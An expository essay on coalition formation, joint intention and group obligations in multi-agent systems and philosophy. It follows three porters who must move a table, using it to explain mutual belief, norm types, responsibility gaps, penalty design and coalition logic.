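# How an agent decides whether to join a coalition or a joint action under rules that bind the group

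## What an agent must settle before it acts with others

Computer scientists and philosophers use the word "agent" for anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it to pursue goals, such as a person, a robot or a trading program. Agents can reach some goals, and comply with some rules, only by acting together. Game theorists, philosophers of action and researchers in multi-agent systems (the branch of computer science that deals with many agents in one environment) have studied how an agent decides whether to join others, with whom and on what terms.

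Take three porters at a concert hall, Ada, Ben and Cleo. A house rule obliges the porters to have a heavy oak table off the stage by six o'clock. The table needs one person at each end, and any two of the three can manage it. Ada could obey a rule about her own uniform whatever Ben and Cleo did. She cannot obey this one by herself, however willing she is, and yet if the table is still there at six she may share the blame. She has a number of things to settle, roughly in this order:

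1. What exactly does the rule require, which porters have to act on it, and who answers for it if nobody does?
2. Does she need help, and is there a group able to move the table?
3. Which groups could do it, and which could cause the rule to be broken?
4. What would each group be worth to her, and whom should she ask?
5. If the job brings a reward, how can the group split it so that nobody does better by walking off?
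6. Should she turn up when Ben may not?
7. What does she commit herself to by agreeing?
8. Once they have started, how do they keep in step, and what must she tell Ben if something goes wrong?
9. May she leave if a better offer comes along, or another duty?

People settle most of these in seconds and without noticing. Anyone who wants a program to do the same has to spell them out.

### Beliefs, payoffs and coalitions

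In the usual, simple model, Ada has beliefs, which are the information she holds about the world and may be wrong, and goals, which are the states of affairs she wants to bring about. Game theorists also assign each outcome a payoff, a number that is higher for outcomes she prefers. When she is unsure what will happen, she can compare her options by expected value, multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

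Suppose that Cleo is away, that a cleared stage is worth 10 to Ada, and that going to the stage costs her 3 whether or not anyone meets her there. If she thinks Ben will come with probability p, going has an expected value of 10p − 3 and staying away has a value of 0, so she should go if p is above 0.3. (The sum is harder when Cleo is around, because Ada can then stay away and hope that the other two will do the lifting.)

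A coalition is a set of agents that act, or could act, together. Its members need not share a goal. For example, Ben may want the stage clear, while Cleo may want only the overtime. The three porters can form seven coalitions, counting each porter alone as one, and four of these can move the table.

A joint action is one whose result depends on the combined contributions of several agents. The stock example is lifting a table. *Annotating Cooperative Plans with Trusted Agents* (Griffiths, Luck and d'Inverno, 2003) uses it to illustrate its definition of a joint action as at least two contributions, each by a different agent and all made at the same time. The paper distinguishes joint actions from concurrent actions, which agents carry out in parallel and need to synchronise only at the start and the end. *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2014)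 draws a similar distinction between lifting a table and sending in reviews for a conference. Both can have a deadline, but each reviewer can act at any time before it, while the people lifting the table must act at the same moment.

To choose the same moment, Ada and Ben must each think about what the other thinks, because Ben will come if he expects Ada and Ada will come if she expects Ben. Theorists handle this with the notion of mutual belief, which *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1999) defines in levels. At level 1 every member of the group believes a statement, at level 2 every member believes that level 1 holds, and so on without end. Mutual belief requires every level to hold at once.

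A group cannot reach mutual belief by exchanging messages that may get lost. If Ada texts Ben "half past five" and Ben answers, Ben does not know whether his answer arrived. Ada can confirm it, but then she does not know whether her confirmation arrived. Each further message adds one level of knowledge about what the other knows, but leaves the next level open. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge that mutual belief is an idealisation that no system can realise if its communication may fail, but they use it anyway.

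### The same movements, joint or not

The definition of a joint action concerns results, so it leaves open whether the contributors mean to produce the result together, and watching them may not settle the matter. In an example Wooldridge and Jennings borrow from the philosopher John Searle, people are sitting in a park when a downpour starts, and they all run to a tree in the middle, the only shelter. Each is trying to stay dry. They may well know what the others are doing, but that makes no difference to what they intend. If the same people were dancers whose choreography called for them to converge on the tree, they might take exactly the same steps, but they would be acting together.

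Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes Searle's original version, which has a built shelter instead of the tree. He infers that if the people and the movements are the same in both cases, the difference must lie in what the individuals intend, perhaps together with their other attitudes. That difference would show as soon as something changed. If the rain stopped halfway, the picnickers would have no reason to keep running, but the dancers would. If one dancer tripped, the others might slow down so that they could still complete the figure together. This matters to Ada because she wants to know what Ben will do when the table sticks in the doorway.

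Even when a task takes two people, it can be unclear whether they are acting together. In another of Searle's examples, which Ludwig discusses, one cook pours while another stirs a hollandaise sauce. If the one who stirs merely noticed the pouring and took advantage of it, they are not intentionally making the sauce together, even though it depends on both of them.

Philosophers increasingly agree that knowing each other's plans is not enough for people to share an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of two people who both plan to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Each may know of the other's plan, and know that the other knows, without the two of them intending to go together. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Searle held that each participant has a special kind of intention, of the form "we are doing this", which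 no combination of individual intentions and mutual beliefs can replace.

The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that people act together when each intends to do their own part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the group mutually believes this. *Shared Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes John Searle's counterexample. A class of business graduates have all learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits humanity, and each sets out to get rich as their part in helping humanity. They appear to meet the proposed conditions, but they are not cooperating. Michael Bratman, who also builds shared intention from ordinary individual intentions, further requires the members to intend that they do the thing together and that their detailed plans fit. Two people who want to paint a house together do not yet share an intention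 if one wants it all green and the other all purple.

Wooldridge and Jennings take individual beliefs and goals as basic and define every group attitude in terms of them, because they hold that only individuals can act. This choice is convenient for people who have to build agents one at a time. It does not answer Searle, who would still deny that a program satisfying all their definitions shared an intention with anyone.

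### From seeing the need to acting as a team

Wooldridge and Jennings wanted to model the whole process of cooperation, starting when an agent recognizes that it could use help. They abstracted four stages from steps shared by systems that engineers had already built: recognition, team formation, plan formation and team action. In one of these systems, the Contract Net protocol, a manager program announces a task, other programs bid for it, the manager awards it, and the winner does the work and reports back.

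The model assumes that agents are autonomous. They take part only if they choose to, so the theory may not assume that they are generally inclined to help. The model therefore also assumes that cooperation can fail, because agents who are free to refuse will sometimes do so.

Recognition takes place inside one agent. Ada has a goal, believes that some particular group could achieve it, and either cannot achieve it alone or would rather not. For example, a porter who could move a table alone might still want help to avoid a back injury. If Ada wrongly believes that nobody can help her, the process never starts.

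In team formation, Ada asks the others to help her move the table. She can only attempt to form a team, because the others may refuse. If the attempt succeeds, the members mutually believe that they can move the table and that each of them is committed to moving it for as long as Ada wants it moved, though they have not yet agreed on how. If the attempt fails, an honest effort should still leave them mutually believing that Ada wants the table moved and thinks they could do it.

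A group forms a plan by negotiating. Its members make proposals, object to them and try to get the plan they prefer, and they may find that they cannot agree. Wooldridge and Jennings thought negotiation too complicated to formalise and required only that, for it to have taken place, at least one member must have proposed a course of action that it believed would work.

Team action begins once the group has a joint intention to carry out an agreed plan. A convention holds the team together while it acts. This is a set of rules about when a member may give up and what it must then tell the others. The team can also fail at this stage, because of an unforeseen event or because a member drops out.

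The model is explicitly idealised. Its stages occur in strict order, though real groups go back and try again. Its agents reveal their true goals and preferences. The convention is taken as given, with no account of how a group adopts one.

The order of the stages is also open to dispute. Griffiths and colleagues have the agent choose a plan before looking for partners, because an agent that does not know how it will reach its goal cannot tell what help it needs. This seems right for the table, since Ada knows from the start that the job takes two people, one at each end. But people who want to build a house may need to form a group before anyone can say what the plan is, so the order of Wooldridge and Jennings seems more natural in that case.

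The model fits a private goal better than a rule that binds a group. In the model, Ben's commitment depends on Ada's goal, so the team may dissolve if she stops caring about the table. But the house rule also applies to Ben, so he has a reason to move the table even if Ada never asks him or loses interest. In *Formalizing the Cooperative Problem Solving Process* (1994), which presents an earlier version of the model, Wooldridge and Jennings noted that an agent might have its own reasons for taking part, but they set such cases aside.

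### Three literatures and their gaps

Coalition theory, the part of game theory that deals with groups, applies to the questions about worth, partners and shares. If the payoff for every outcome is known, theorists can work out which groups are worth forming and whether anyone would gain by leaving. Wooldridge and Jennings accepted that game theory helps to explain when cooperation arises and when it is likely to succeed, but they called it "not generally a good engineering tool". It requires a payoff for each outcome, which nobody can supply for many real problems, and it describes what an ideal agent would choose but not how an actual agent could compute that choice. Griffiths and Luck (2003), in *Coalition Formation through Motivation and Trust*, add that to total a group's gain and divide it fairly, either an outside system must do the calculation or the agents must disclose, at least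 in part, what the outcome is worth to them.

Wooldridge and Jennings's complaint has force, but half of it also applies to their own model. They concede that nobody can run the model directly, because the logic in which they state it is far too hard to compute with. They offer it as a specification from which a programmer could derive data structures and algorithms, and a game theorist could defend an equilibrium in much the same way.

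Joint-intention theory describes what agents are committed to once they agree to act together, when they may stop, and what they must tell one another. It is weakest at explaining why they would agree. Wooldridge and Jennings write that if the group is "helpfully inclined" towards the agent who asks, the process will go on to the next stage, but they don't specify why a group would be so inclined because the reasons vary by domain. This gap is awkward because the theory starts without assuming that agents are benevolent.

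Griffiths and colleagues set out to explain why self-interested agents should cooperate at all, given the risks. In Griffiths and Luck's version, an agent checks each request against three things. Its motivations, or standing high-level desires, determine whether it wants to help. Its existing intentions determine whether it can. Its trust in the requester, a number between 0 and 1 that rises after successful dealings and falls after failures, determines how risky helping looks. Griffiths and Luck also point out that an agent that judges each request only by its current goals can miss cooperation that would benefit it over time. Ben may refuse to help Ada today because he has no use for a cleared stage, then need her help with a piano next week, when both would have done better by helping each other.

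This explains why Ben would agree, but it also brings back something very like the payoffs that Wooldridge and Jennings wanted to do without. Griffiths and Luck describe the value an agent places on an outcome, given its motivations, as analogous to utility. Unlike the coalition theorists, they hold that one agent's value cannot be compared with another's, so there is no group total to divide. Any account of why an agent agrees to help probably needs some ranking of outcomes.

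In research on norms, Aldewereld and colleagues observe that "group G should achieve X" is incomplete because it does not specify who in the group has to act or who is to blame if nothing happens. Their formalism makes both explicit and lets agents break a group obligation into parts. For example, if the group is obliged to lift a table, and the table goes up exactly when both ends do, an agent can derive an obligation to lift end A and an obligation to lift end B.

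To settle which porter takes which end, the agents call a procedure named "coordinate", which returns success or failure. Aldewereld and colleagues leave the workings of this procedure to other researchers. Aldewereld and colleagues also assume that agents "do as they are told" when someone with power over them asks, and their algorithm has only a placeholder for the case where an agent decides against complying. So this work doesn't cover Ben's reasons for turning up either. Ada can use it only for the first item on her list, which is whether the rule about the table is addressed to each porter, to any two of them or to all three.

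## Reading a rule addressed to a group: who must act and who is blamed

The house rule does not specify which porters must lift the table or who is held responsible if nobody does. If the table is still on the stage at six, the manager might reprimand all three porters, only those on the rota, or the head porter, who was supposed to organise them.

These uncertainties rarely arise with a rule for one person, because that person normally has to act and also takes the blame. For groups, Aldewereld and colleagues distinguish three sets of agents. The addressees are the agents to whom the norm applies. The actors have to bring about the result the norm requires or avoid the one it prohibits. The responsibles have to make sure that the group complies, and they face the penalty if it doesn't.

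A rule's addressees, the actors who must carry it out, and the parties responsible for a breach can be different people. Children under 16 must attend school, so they are both addressees and actors, but their parents are held responsible for truancy. Suppose a removal company signs a contract to move the contents of a house, including a piano it is not equipped to handle, and hires a subcontractor to move the piano. The company is the addressee and the responsible party, but the subcontractor is the actor.

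### Nine kinds of group norm

Aldewereld and colleagues classify group norms by who must act and who is blamed. Each member may have to act separately, the members may have to act together, or one member or a few may act for the rest. Blame can fall on each member individually, on the group as a whole, or on a representative. Combining these possibilities gives nine types, which they illustrate mostly with examples from schools and offices.

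| | Each member answers | A representative answers | The whole group answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member acts** | Reviewers must return their reviews by the deadline | Employees must do a task, but management takes the blame if it goes wrong | Every child must clean their own worktable, or the class misses its break |
| **A representative acts** | The group leader must hand in the report by noon, or each student fails | The secretary must take the minutes, and the chair answers for them | The child who broke the flowerpot must confess, or the class misses its break |
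| **The group acts together** | Children may not enter the shop in groups of more than three | PhD students must pack their supervisor's things, or the supervisor gets the blame | The children must clean the classroom together, or the class misses its break |

A reviewer who has sent in her reviews can forget about the norm, whatever the other reviewers do. A child who has cleaned her worktable may still lose her break if her neighbour is lazy, so she has a reason to check on him, although the rule does not require her to clean his table. When the class has to clean the room together, no child can finish the job alone, and the children have to agree on who does what. Any child can obey the shop rule by staying out, but whether going in is an offence depends on how many others go in too.

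The flowerpot rule fits awkwardly in its place in the table. Nobody appointed the culprit to act for the class, and the other children may not know who it is. They could all want to comply and still not know whom to ask.

Ada's rule also needs some interpretation, because acting together in the formal version of the classification means that every addressee takes part, but two porters are enough to lift the table. The rule therefore belongs in the middle row, with a pair of porters as the representative. The manager has not said which pair, so it is simplest to count all three porters as possible actors and let them decide among themselves who lifts.

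### Obligations and prohibitions in symbols

To write such a norm down, let G be the addressees, A the actors, R the responsibles, φ the required result and δ the deadline. Aldewereld and colleagues attach the three sets as small letters to an O for "obligatory". On one line, the norm can be written as

O(G, A, R) φ < δ

This means that G have an obligation that A bring about φ before δ, and R are responsible for that obligation. Replacing O with F, for "forbidden", gives a prohibition that lapses at δ. A set can be a list of names or a description such as "the porters on duty tonight". With a description, the hall doesn't have to rewrite its rule whenever it hires someone.

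The definition of an obligation describes what can happen from now on. In every possible future, the deadline comes at some point. Up to a certain moment, the actors have not yet brought about φ and there is no violation. Then one of two things happens. Either the actors bring about φ before the deadline, and from the next moment on nobody can ever violate this obligation, or the deadline comes first and there is a violation. In symbols:

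∀[ ◇δ ∧ ( (¬δ ∧ ¬stit(A, φ) ∧ ¬viol) U ( (¬δ ∧ stit(A, φ) ∧ ○∀□¬viol) ∨ (δ ∧ viol) ) ) ]

Here ∀ means "in every possible future", ◇ "at some time", □ "always", ○ "at the next moment", U "until", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", and ∨ "or". stit(A, φ) means that A sees to it that φ. viol is short for a statement that a violation has occurred, which also specifies the three sets and the result concerned. The definition uses the logician A. R. Anderson's idea, published in 1958, of explaining "you must do it" as "if you don't, there will be a violation".

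If Ada and Ben carry the table off at half past five, they have met the obligation for good, even if somebody carries the table back ten minutes later. Aldewereld and colleagues define only obligations to achieve something and leave obligations to maintain something, such as keeping the stage clear all evening, for later work.

The result is stranger if a passing stagehand moves the table at five without being asked. The stage is clear, but the porters did not see to it, so under a literal reading of the definition there is a violation at six. If the porters had asked the stagehand to move the table, they could have claimed to have seen to it, because a norm about a result allows the actors to produce it themselves or find someone else who will.

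The prohibition has a similar form:

∀[ (¬δ ∧ ¬stit(A, φ) ∧ ¬viol) U ( (¬δ ∧ stit(A, φ) ∧ viol) ∨ (δ ∧ ∀□¬viol) ) ]

A prohibition stays in force and unviolated until either the actors bring about the forbidden result, which violates it immediately, or it lapses, after which nobody can violate it. Aldewereld and colleagues also intend to allow prohibitions that never lapse. Their formula doesn't quite allow this if the "until" operator, U, has its standard meaning in temporal logic, where "p until q" implies that q eventually happens. A permanent prohibition that everybody obeys would then make the formula false. A weaker "until", which doesn't require q to happen, would fix this.

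### Passing the task on

Blaming the head porter for the table would be pointless if no porter had to obey him. Aldewereld and colleagues therefore require every actor to be under the power of at least one responsible and at least one addressee. They require no such relation between addressees and responsibles, so a norm may, for example, address junior engineers and make a senior manager responsible for what the machine operators do.

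Power here is a relation between roles in an organisation. An agent whose role has power over another role may ask anyone in that role for help, and they should give it without question. If the events office has power over the head porter and the head porter has power over the porters, the events office has power over the porters too. Every role also has power over itself, so Ada and Ben, who are both porters, oddly have power over each other. In such a group of equals, everyone may give orders to the others and should obey theirs.

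The agents use these relations to find someone who will do the job. Suppose the hall changes its rule so that Elena, who runs the events office, must have the table removed by six. The head porter and the stage manager are responsible for removing it, and the porters move it. Elena has power over the head porter but not over the stage manager, who has no power over the porters.

Every agent first checks whether it is one of the norm's addressees, then whether it is one of the agents responsible, and then whether it is one of the actors. It runs a further routine for each of these sets it belongs to. If it belongs to none, it can ignore the norm.

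Elena is an addressee. Following her routine, she lists the responsibles she has power over, here the head porter, and asks each in turn until one takes care of the matter. If they all fail, she goes directly to the actors under her power. If that fails too, the routine returns failure.

The head porter is a responsible, so he and the stage manager first agree on which of them will take charge. They may also divide the norm at this point. If the rule covered chairs as well as the table, one of them could answer for the chairs and the other for the table. Whoever takes charge lists the actors they have power over and asks them one by one, stopping at the first who succeeds. When the head porter asks Ada, she runs the actors' routine, in which she looks for groups that include her and could do the job, then tries to get one of those groups to agree.

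If the head porter and the stage manager agree that the stage manager should take charge, the attempt fails, because there is no porter the stage manager can ask. Aldewereld and colleagues point out the same problem in an example about cloud-computing services. The agreement about who is in charge must therefore account for who can give orders to whom.

Under the original rule Ada belongs to all three sets, so she may call on herself, first as an addressee, then as a responsible and finally as an actor. The search is thorough but can be slow. Aldewereld and colleagues give its worst case as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of ways to pick one addressee, one responsible and one actor. With three porters in every set, n is 27, and 2²⁷ is about 134 million. The search is certain to end only if the power relation contains no loops, which would let agents pass a task round in a circle.

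The responsibles' routine also seems wrong for prohibitions. Suppose the table is an antique that the porters must not move. The head porter asks Ada, who promises not to touch it. Her promise ensures that neither she and Ben nor she and Cleo will move it, so the routine counts this as success and stops. But Ben and Cleo could still carry the table away together. A prohibition requires every group that could break it to hold back, while one willing actor can be enough to start fulfilling an obligation.

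### Turning a group's obligation into individual ones

Aldewereld and colleagues contrast their approach to collective obligations with two earlier ones. In one of these, José Carmo and Olga Pacheco treat a norm on a group as shorthand for a norm on all or some of its members. This works for the example of the reviewers but not for that of the table, because a rule that each porter, or some porter, must move the table would impose an obligation that no porter can fulfil alone.

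Davide Grossi, Lambèr Royakkers and Frank Dignum treat a collective obligation as a complex action to which the members contribute simpler actions. This suits the table example much better because one porter can lift end A and another end B. They also ask which individual should be blamed if the group fails. Aldewereld and colleagues object that this work covers only obligations, so it cannot express the rule about children in the shop. They also argue that both earlier approaches deal with shared responsibility but neglect shared action, so they leave out who has to act.

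Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, builds on the nine types and puts one member in charge of dividing the obligation. This member draws up a team plan, a set of individual norms chosen so that the group will have met its obligation if everyone obeys. No individual deadline may fall after the group's. In one example, a family has two days to prepare a birthday surprise for the mother. The father tells the son to buy flour and milk and the daughter to buy flowers, and he assigns himself to make pancakes after the son has been to the shop. Each norm has its own penalty, such as no television for the son and no beer for the father. Because the person in charge can create obligations for others, Dybalova adds that other norms must limit what that person may demand.

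A team plan guarantees success only if everyone obeys it, and gives poor guidance when somebody does not. Suppose Ada is obliged to lift end A of a table and Ben to lift end B, but Ben stays at home. If Ada lifts her end alone, she fulfils her obligation but achieves nothing and may scratch the floor. If she sensibly leaves the table alone, she breaks her obligation even though Ben is at fault.

Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, distinguish an individual obligation from a member obligation, which an agent has because it belongs to a group with an obligation. They argue that a group can be obliged to bring something about even if no individual in it is. Each member is then obliged to help ensure that the group fulfils its obligation. On this view Ada's obligation to the hall is to help get the table moved, which may mean phoning Ben or finding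 Cleo, rather than to raise end A.

*Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that the case of the absent partner is central, because we cannot tell what a collective obligation demands of the members until we know what they should do if others will not do their part. It also rejects the view that a member is excused as soon as she reasonably believes that the others will not cooperate. This seems right for the porters. If a reasonable belief were enough to excuse them, Ada and Ben could each stay at home because each had heard that the other was lazy, and neither would have done anything wrong.

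### Who could have prevented the failure

So far the hall decides who is responsible by writing it into the rule. We can also judge who deserves blame by what each agent was able to do. On a common view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to attack it. Computer scientists have turned it into a precise test, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

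Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply this test to the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. The president gives the order, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart, so nobody can turn both. If the missiles fly, the president and both officers are responsible, because any one of them could have stopped the launch. If the president gives the order and one officer refuses to turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, which Naumov and Tao call a responsibility gap. Neither officer could have guaranteed a launch, since the other might have refused too.

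Ada and Ben are in the same position as the officers. Either one can keep the table where it is, but neither can make sure that it moves. If they move it, both are responsible, and if they don't, neither is. So by this test, nobody is to blame in exactly the situation for which the hall wrote its rule.

Naumov and Tao prove that such gaps are hard to avoid. When everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no gap if and only if, however it unfolds, some agent can at some point secure either outcome alone. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. In one of their examples, a dean may decide a question personally or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can settle the vote alone, so none is responsible for the result. The dean is responsible in every case, because the dean could have decided otherwise.

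When several people are responsible at once, they too may pass the blame round in a circle. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which agents move one after another and know all the earlier moves. If Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress then fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. With two agents, the only way to rule out such overlaps is to let one of them decide everything. With more, the procedure must again be an elected dictatorship. Majority voting by paper ballot avoids this result because the voters act at the same time, but, as the dean's committee shows, it can leave no voter responsible at all.

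The power conditions help agents delegate, and they also affect whether blame agrees with the test. If the porters obey, the head porter can get the table moved by sending two of them, or leave it in place by sending nobody. He can secure either outcome, so blaming him agrees with the test. If the porters may refuse, it no longer does, because he can guarantee neither outcome. The hall can still hold him responsible, but it would be punishing him for something he could not be sure of preventing.

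The test is also very demanding. If Ben waits on the stage and Ada stays in bed, most people would blame Ada, but by this test she is not responsible, because she could not guarantee that Ben would come. Under a less demanding test, Ada is responsible if the table would have moved had she turned up, given what the others did. She is then responsible if Ben came, but if both stayed away, neither is responsible, since neither could have moved the table alone.

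### Sharing out the fine

Aldewereld and colleagues leave the division of penalties to future work but name some difficulties. If nobody did anything towards a group obligation, they would punish all the actors equally. Prohibitions are harder. For example, if a lift may carry at most eight people and a ninth steps in, it is unclear whether to punish only the ninth person or everyone inside.

How an organisation can penalise a group depends on what it can observe, and Dybalova distinguishes three situations. If it cannot observe what the agents do, it has to divide the penalty evenly. If it can see who carried out their individual norms, it can punish those who did not. If it can see everything, it can weigh each agent's contribution and excuse those whom circumstances prevented from doing their part. When people have to act together, partial observation is often not enough to identify who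 was at fault. If two porters are seen taking hold of a table and it is later found on the floor, those observations don't show who let go.

The form of the penalty also matters. Unlike a fine, a missed break is not easy to divide among the members of a group, but a teacher can make every child miss the whole break.

In an earlier poster, *Programming norm-aware multi-agent systems with group norms*, Dybalova proposed that an agent should receive the maximum penalty if it alone caused the violation, and the minimum if none of the responsible agents did their part. The thesis gives an example in which four agents must surround a virtual coin in a location-based game, and the group penalty for failing is 1,000 points. If none of them complies, each loses 250 points, but if only one fails to comply, that agent loses all 1,000. This fits the common feeling that it is worse to be the only one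 who let the others down.

It may still fail to get the job done. Suppose that Cleo is away, that the effort of turning up is as bad for Ada or Ben as a fine of 4, and that neither cares about the stage for its own sake. The hall fines a porter who stays away 9 if the other turns up and 2 if the other also stays away. It never fines a porter who turns up, even if the table does not move. Ada's losses are then as follows.

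| | Ben turns up | Ben stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada turns up** | 4 | 4 |
| **Ada stays away** | 9 | 2 |

Ada does better by doing whatever Ben does, and the same holds for Ben. So if both turn up, or both stay away, neither gains by switching alone. The porters would prefer that both stay away, since each then loses 2 instead of 4, but the hall would be left with 4 in fines and a table still on its stage.

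Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If Ada thinks that Ben will turn up with probability p, her expected fine for staying away is 9p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 7p. This exceeds 4, the effort of turning up, when p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. In general, if the effort is equivalent to a fine of c, and the high and low fines are h and l, with l < c < h, turning up is better for her when p is above (c − l)/(h − l). Raising the high fine from 9 to 42 lowers the threshold to 5 per cent. But if Ada is certain that Ben won't turn up, raising the high fine gives her no reason to turn up either.

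Raising the low fine above 4 works better, because turning up is then cheaper whatever Ben does. Dividing a total fine of 9 equally among those who stayed away would be enough, because two absent porters would then pay 4.50 each. In the game with the coin, the lowest penalty is 250, so an agent that cares only about points should comply whenever it loses fewer than 250 points by doing so.

Dybalova also describes kinds of software agent that would handle such fines differently. A socially altruistic agent always assumes it will face the full penalty, so it puts the group's norm before its own goals. An optimistic agent assumes nobody else will do their part and that it will pay only a fraction. With fines of 9 and 2, two altruistic porters would clear the stage, while two optimistic ones would leave the table on it. Both outcomes are stable, but only the optimists would have predicted their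 fines correctly, because the altruists would pay none. A fully aware agent watches the others and raises the norm's priority when they are close to finishing. If everyone waits to see what the others do, the table could stay on the stage in this case too.

All these calculations assume that the hall knows who turned up. Suppose instead that it can see only whether the table has been moved, and fines each porter an amount f if the table is still there at six. If Ben stays away, Ada loses f if she stays at home and f + 4 if she makes the trip for nothing. She is therefore 4 better off staying at home, however large the fine.

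## Whether the agent needs others, and whether a group is able

Once Ada knows that the house rule applies to her, she must work out whether she needs help with the table and whether any group could move it. Wooldridge and Jennings treat both questions as part of recognition, the first stage of their model. Under their formal definition of the potential for cooperation, Ada must believe that her goal has not yet been achieved and that a particular group can jointly achieve it. She must also be unable to achieve it alone, or want to avoid every action of her own that she believes would achieve it.

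Ada's belief about the group may be false, but it has to be about a particular group. Thinking that somebody in the building must be able to help is not enough. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that this may be too strict, because agents often ask for help without knowing who can give it, as the manager does in the Contract Net protocol. The group doesn't have to include Ada, so she may see potential for cooperation in getting Ben and Cleo to move the table while she does something else.

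An agent may also prefer help because it gets a quicker or more accurate result, but the formal definition requires more than a mild preference. If Ada could wheel the table away on a trolley and does not mind doing so, there is no potential for cooperation, even if she and Ben would finish sooner together.

### Knowing an action that works

Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish two types of individual ability, building on a definition by the computer scientist Robert Moore. Ada has type 1 ability if there is an action that she correctly believes she can perform and that is certain to achieve her goal. She must know which action it is. Suppose the trolley is behind a door with a four-digit lock. Ada can key in any of the 10,000 codes, one of which opens the door, but she lacks type 1 ability to open it if she doesn't know the right code.

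Type 2 ability also covers an agent that knows how to find out what it needs to know. If Ada knows the code is in the manager's diary and can get to the diary, she is able to open the door. The definition allows only one such step, so she would count as unable if she first had to phone the manager to learn where the diary was. This seems too strict.

Wooldridge and Jennings also assume that agents who are unable to do something know they are unable. This rules out a porter who overestimates her strength and tries to drag the table away alone until it is too late to fetch Ben.

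For joint ability, they replace one agent's belief with the group's mutual belief. In the simplest version, a group g is able to achieve φ if

∃α [ M-Bel(g, Agts(α, g) ∧ Achieves(α, φ)) ∧ Agts(α, g) ∧ Achieves(α, φ) ]

Here ∃α means "there is an action α", M-Bel(g, …) means that the members of g mutually believe what follows, and Agts(α, g) means that exactly the members of g are needed to perform α. Achieves(α, φ) means that α can happen and that φ is true whenever α has happened. The last two terms require the belief to be correct. Because "there is an action" comes before "mutually believe", the members must know of a particular action that works. As with individuals, a second version lets the group first do something to find out which action works.

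### Ability without knowledge

In the coalition logic of Pauly (2002), *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and their choices together determine what happens next. A coalition is effective for a result if its members have a combination of actions that guarantees it, whatever the other agents do. Pauly writes this as [C]φ, where C is the coalition and φ the result. The logic does not represent what agents know.

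Ada and Ben are effective for moving the table because they can take one end each and Cleo can't stop them. If Cleo could bolt the stage door, they would no longer be effective, even if she never would, because the test depends on anything outsiders could do, however unlikely.

A rule that binds outsiders can therefore make a group able to do something it otherwise could not. *Big, but not unruly* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) gives an example in percentages, restated here for ten agents. Each agent must work on one of two tasks. The first succeeds if eight or nine agents work on it, and the second if between two and six do. Both succeed only if exactly eight agents choose the first and two choose the second, so only all ten together can guarantee that both succeed.

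Now suppose that six of the ten want both tasks done. The other four might all choose the second task, which would leave at most six for the first. A rule that forbids two of these four to work on the second task prevents this. If the four obey the rule and the six can see what they have chosen, the six can always divide themselves so that both tasks get done. The rule gives the six this ability without changing any of them.

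### Why the abilities of separate groups add up

In coalition logic, if two coalitions have no members in common, and one can guarantee φ and the other can guarantee ψ, then together they can guarantee both. Suppose Ada and Ben can get the table off the stage whatever anyone else does, and Cleo and the head porter can likewise get the piano off. Each pair's plan works whatever the other pair does, so if both pairs carry out their plans at the same time, both the table and the piano will leave the stage.

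The argument fails if the groups overlap. Ada and Ben may be able to move the table, and Ben and Cleo the piano, but Ben can't carry both at once. The argument also implies that two separate groups can never have the power to guarantee opposite results. If one could guarantee that the table leaves and the other that it stays, together they could guarantee that it both leaves and stays, which is impossible.

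*A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju, 2024) drops the principle that abilities add up, because one agent's action may prevent another's. Suppose Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory where toxic gas may leak. If there are two gas masks, each can make sure that he survives, and together they can make sure that both do. If there is only one mask, each can still make sure that he survives by putting it on, but they can't both do so.

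A defender of coalition logic could reply that Adam can reach for the mask, but Bob might get there first. Adam then can't guarantee his own survival, so there are no two abilities to combine. Li and Ju answer that people can always try anything at the same time, so this reply makes every joint action available and the notion of availability trivial. They also point out that when two people try to sit on one chair, it may not be settled who gets it, while coalition logic requires a single outcome. These are good reasons for a logician to want the weaker logic. But Adam has to decide whether he can rely on the mask, and for him the safer reading is that Bob may grab it first.

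### Two buttons

Suppose the porters have put the table in a goods lift. The lift moves only if Ada, upstairs, and Ben, in the basement, press buttons of the same colour at the same moment. Each has a red button and a green button. They know all this, but they have only one try and can't talk.

| | Ben presses red | Ben presses green |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada presses red** | The lift moves | Nothing happens |
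| **Ada presses green** | Nothing happens | The lift moves |

In coalition logic, Ada and Ben are able to move the lift, because it is guaranteed to move if they both press red or both press green. But because either colour works, Ada cannot tell which one Ben will choose. If each picks at random, they fail half the time.

Taken literally, Wooldridge and Jennings's definition counts the pair as able. The definition depends on what the members know, and Ada and Ben mutually believe that pressing red together would move the lift, so there is a particular joint action that they know works. Wooldridge and Jennings leave the choice between such actions to plan formation, but Ada and Ben have no way to negotiate.

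The two accounts do disagree if only one colour works and neither porter knows which. In coalition logic the pair is still able, because some combination guarantees success. By Wooldridge and Jennings's definition it is not, because the porters don't know which combination that is. Letting them talk would not help. Hawke's *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* gives a similar example, in which two generals can communicate but can win only by attacking when the enemy changes its guard, and neither knows when that is.

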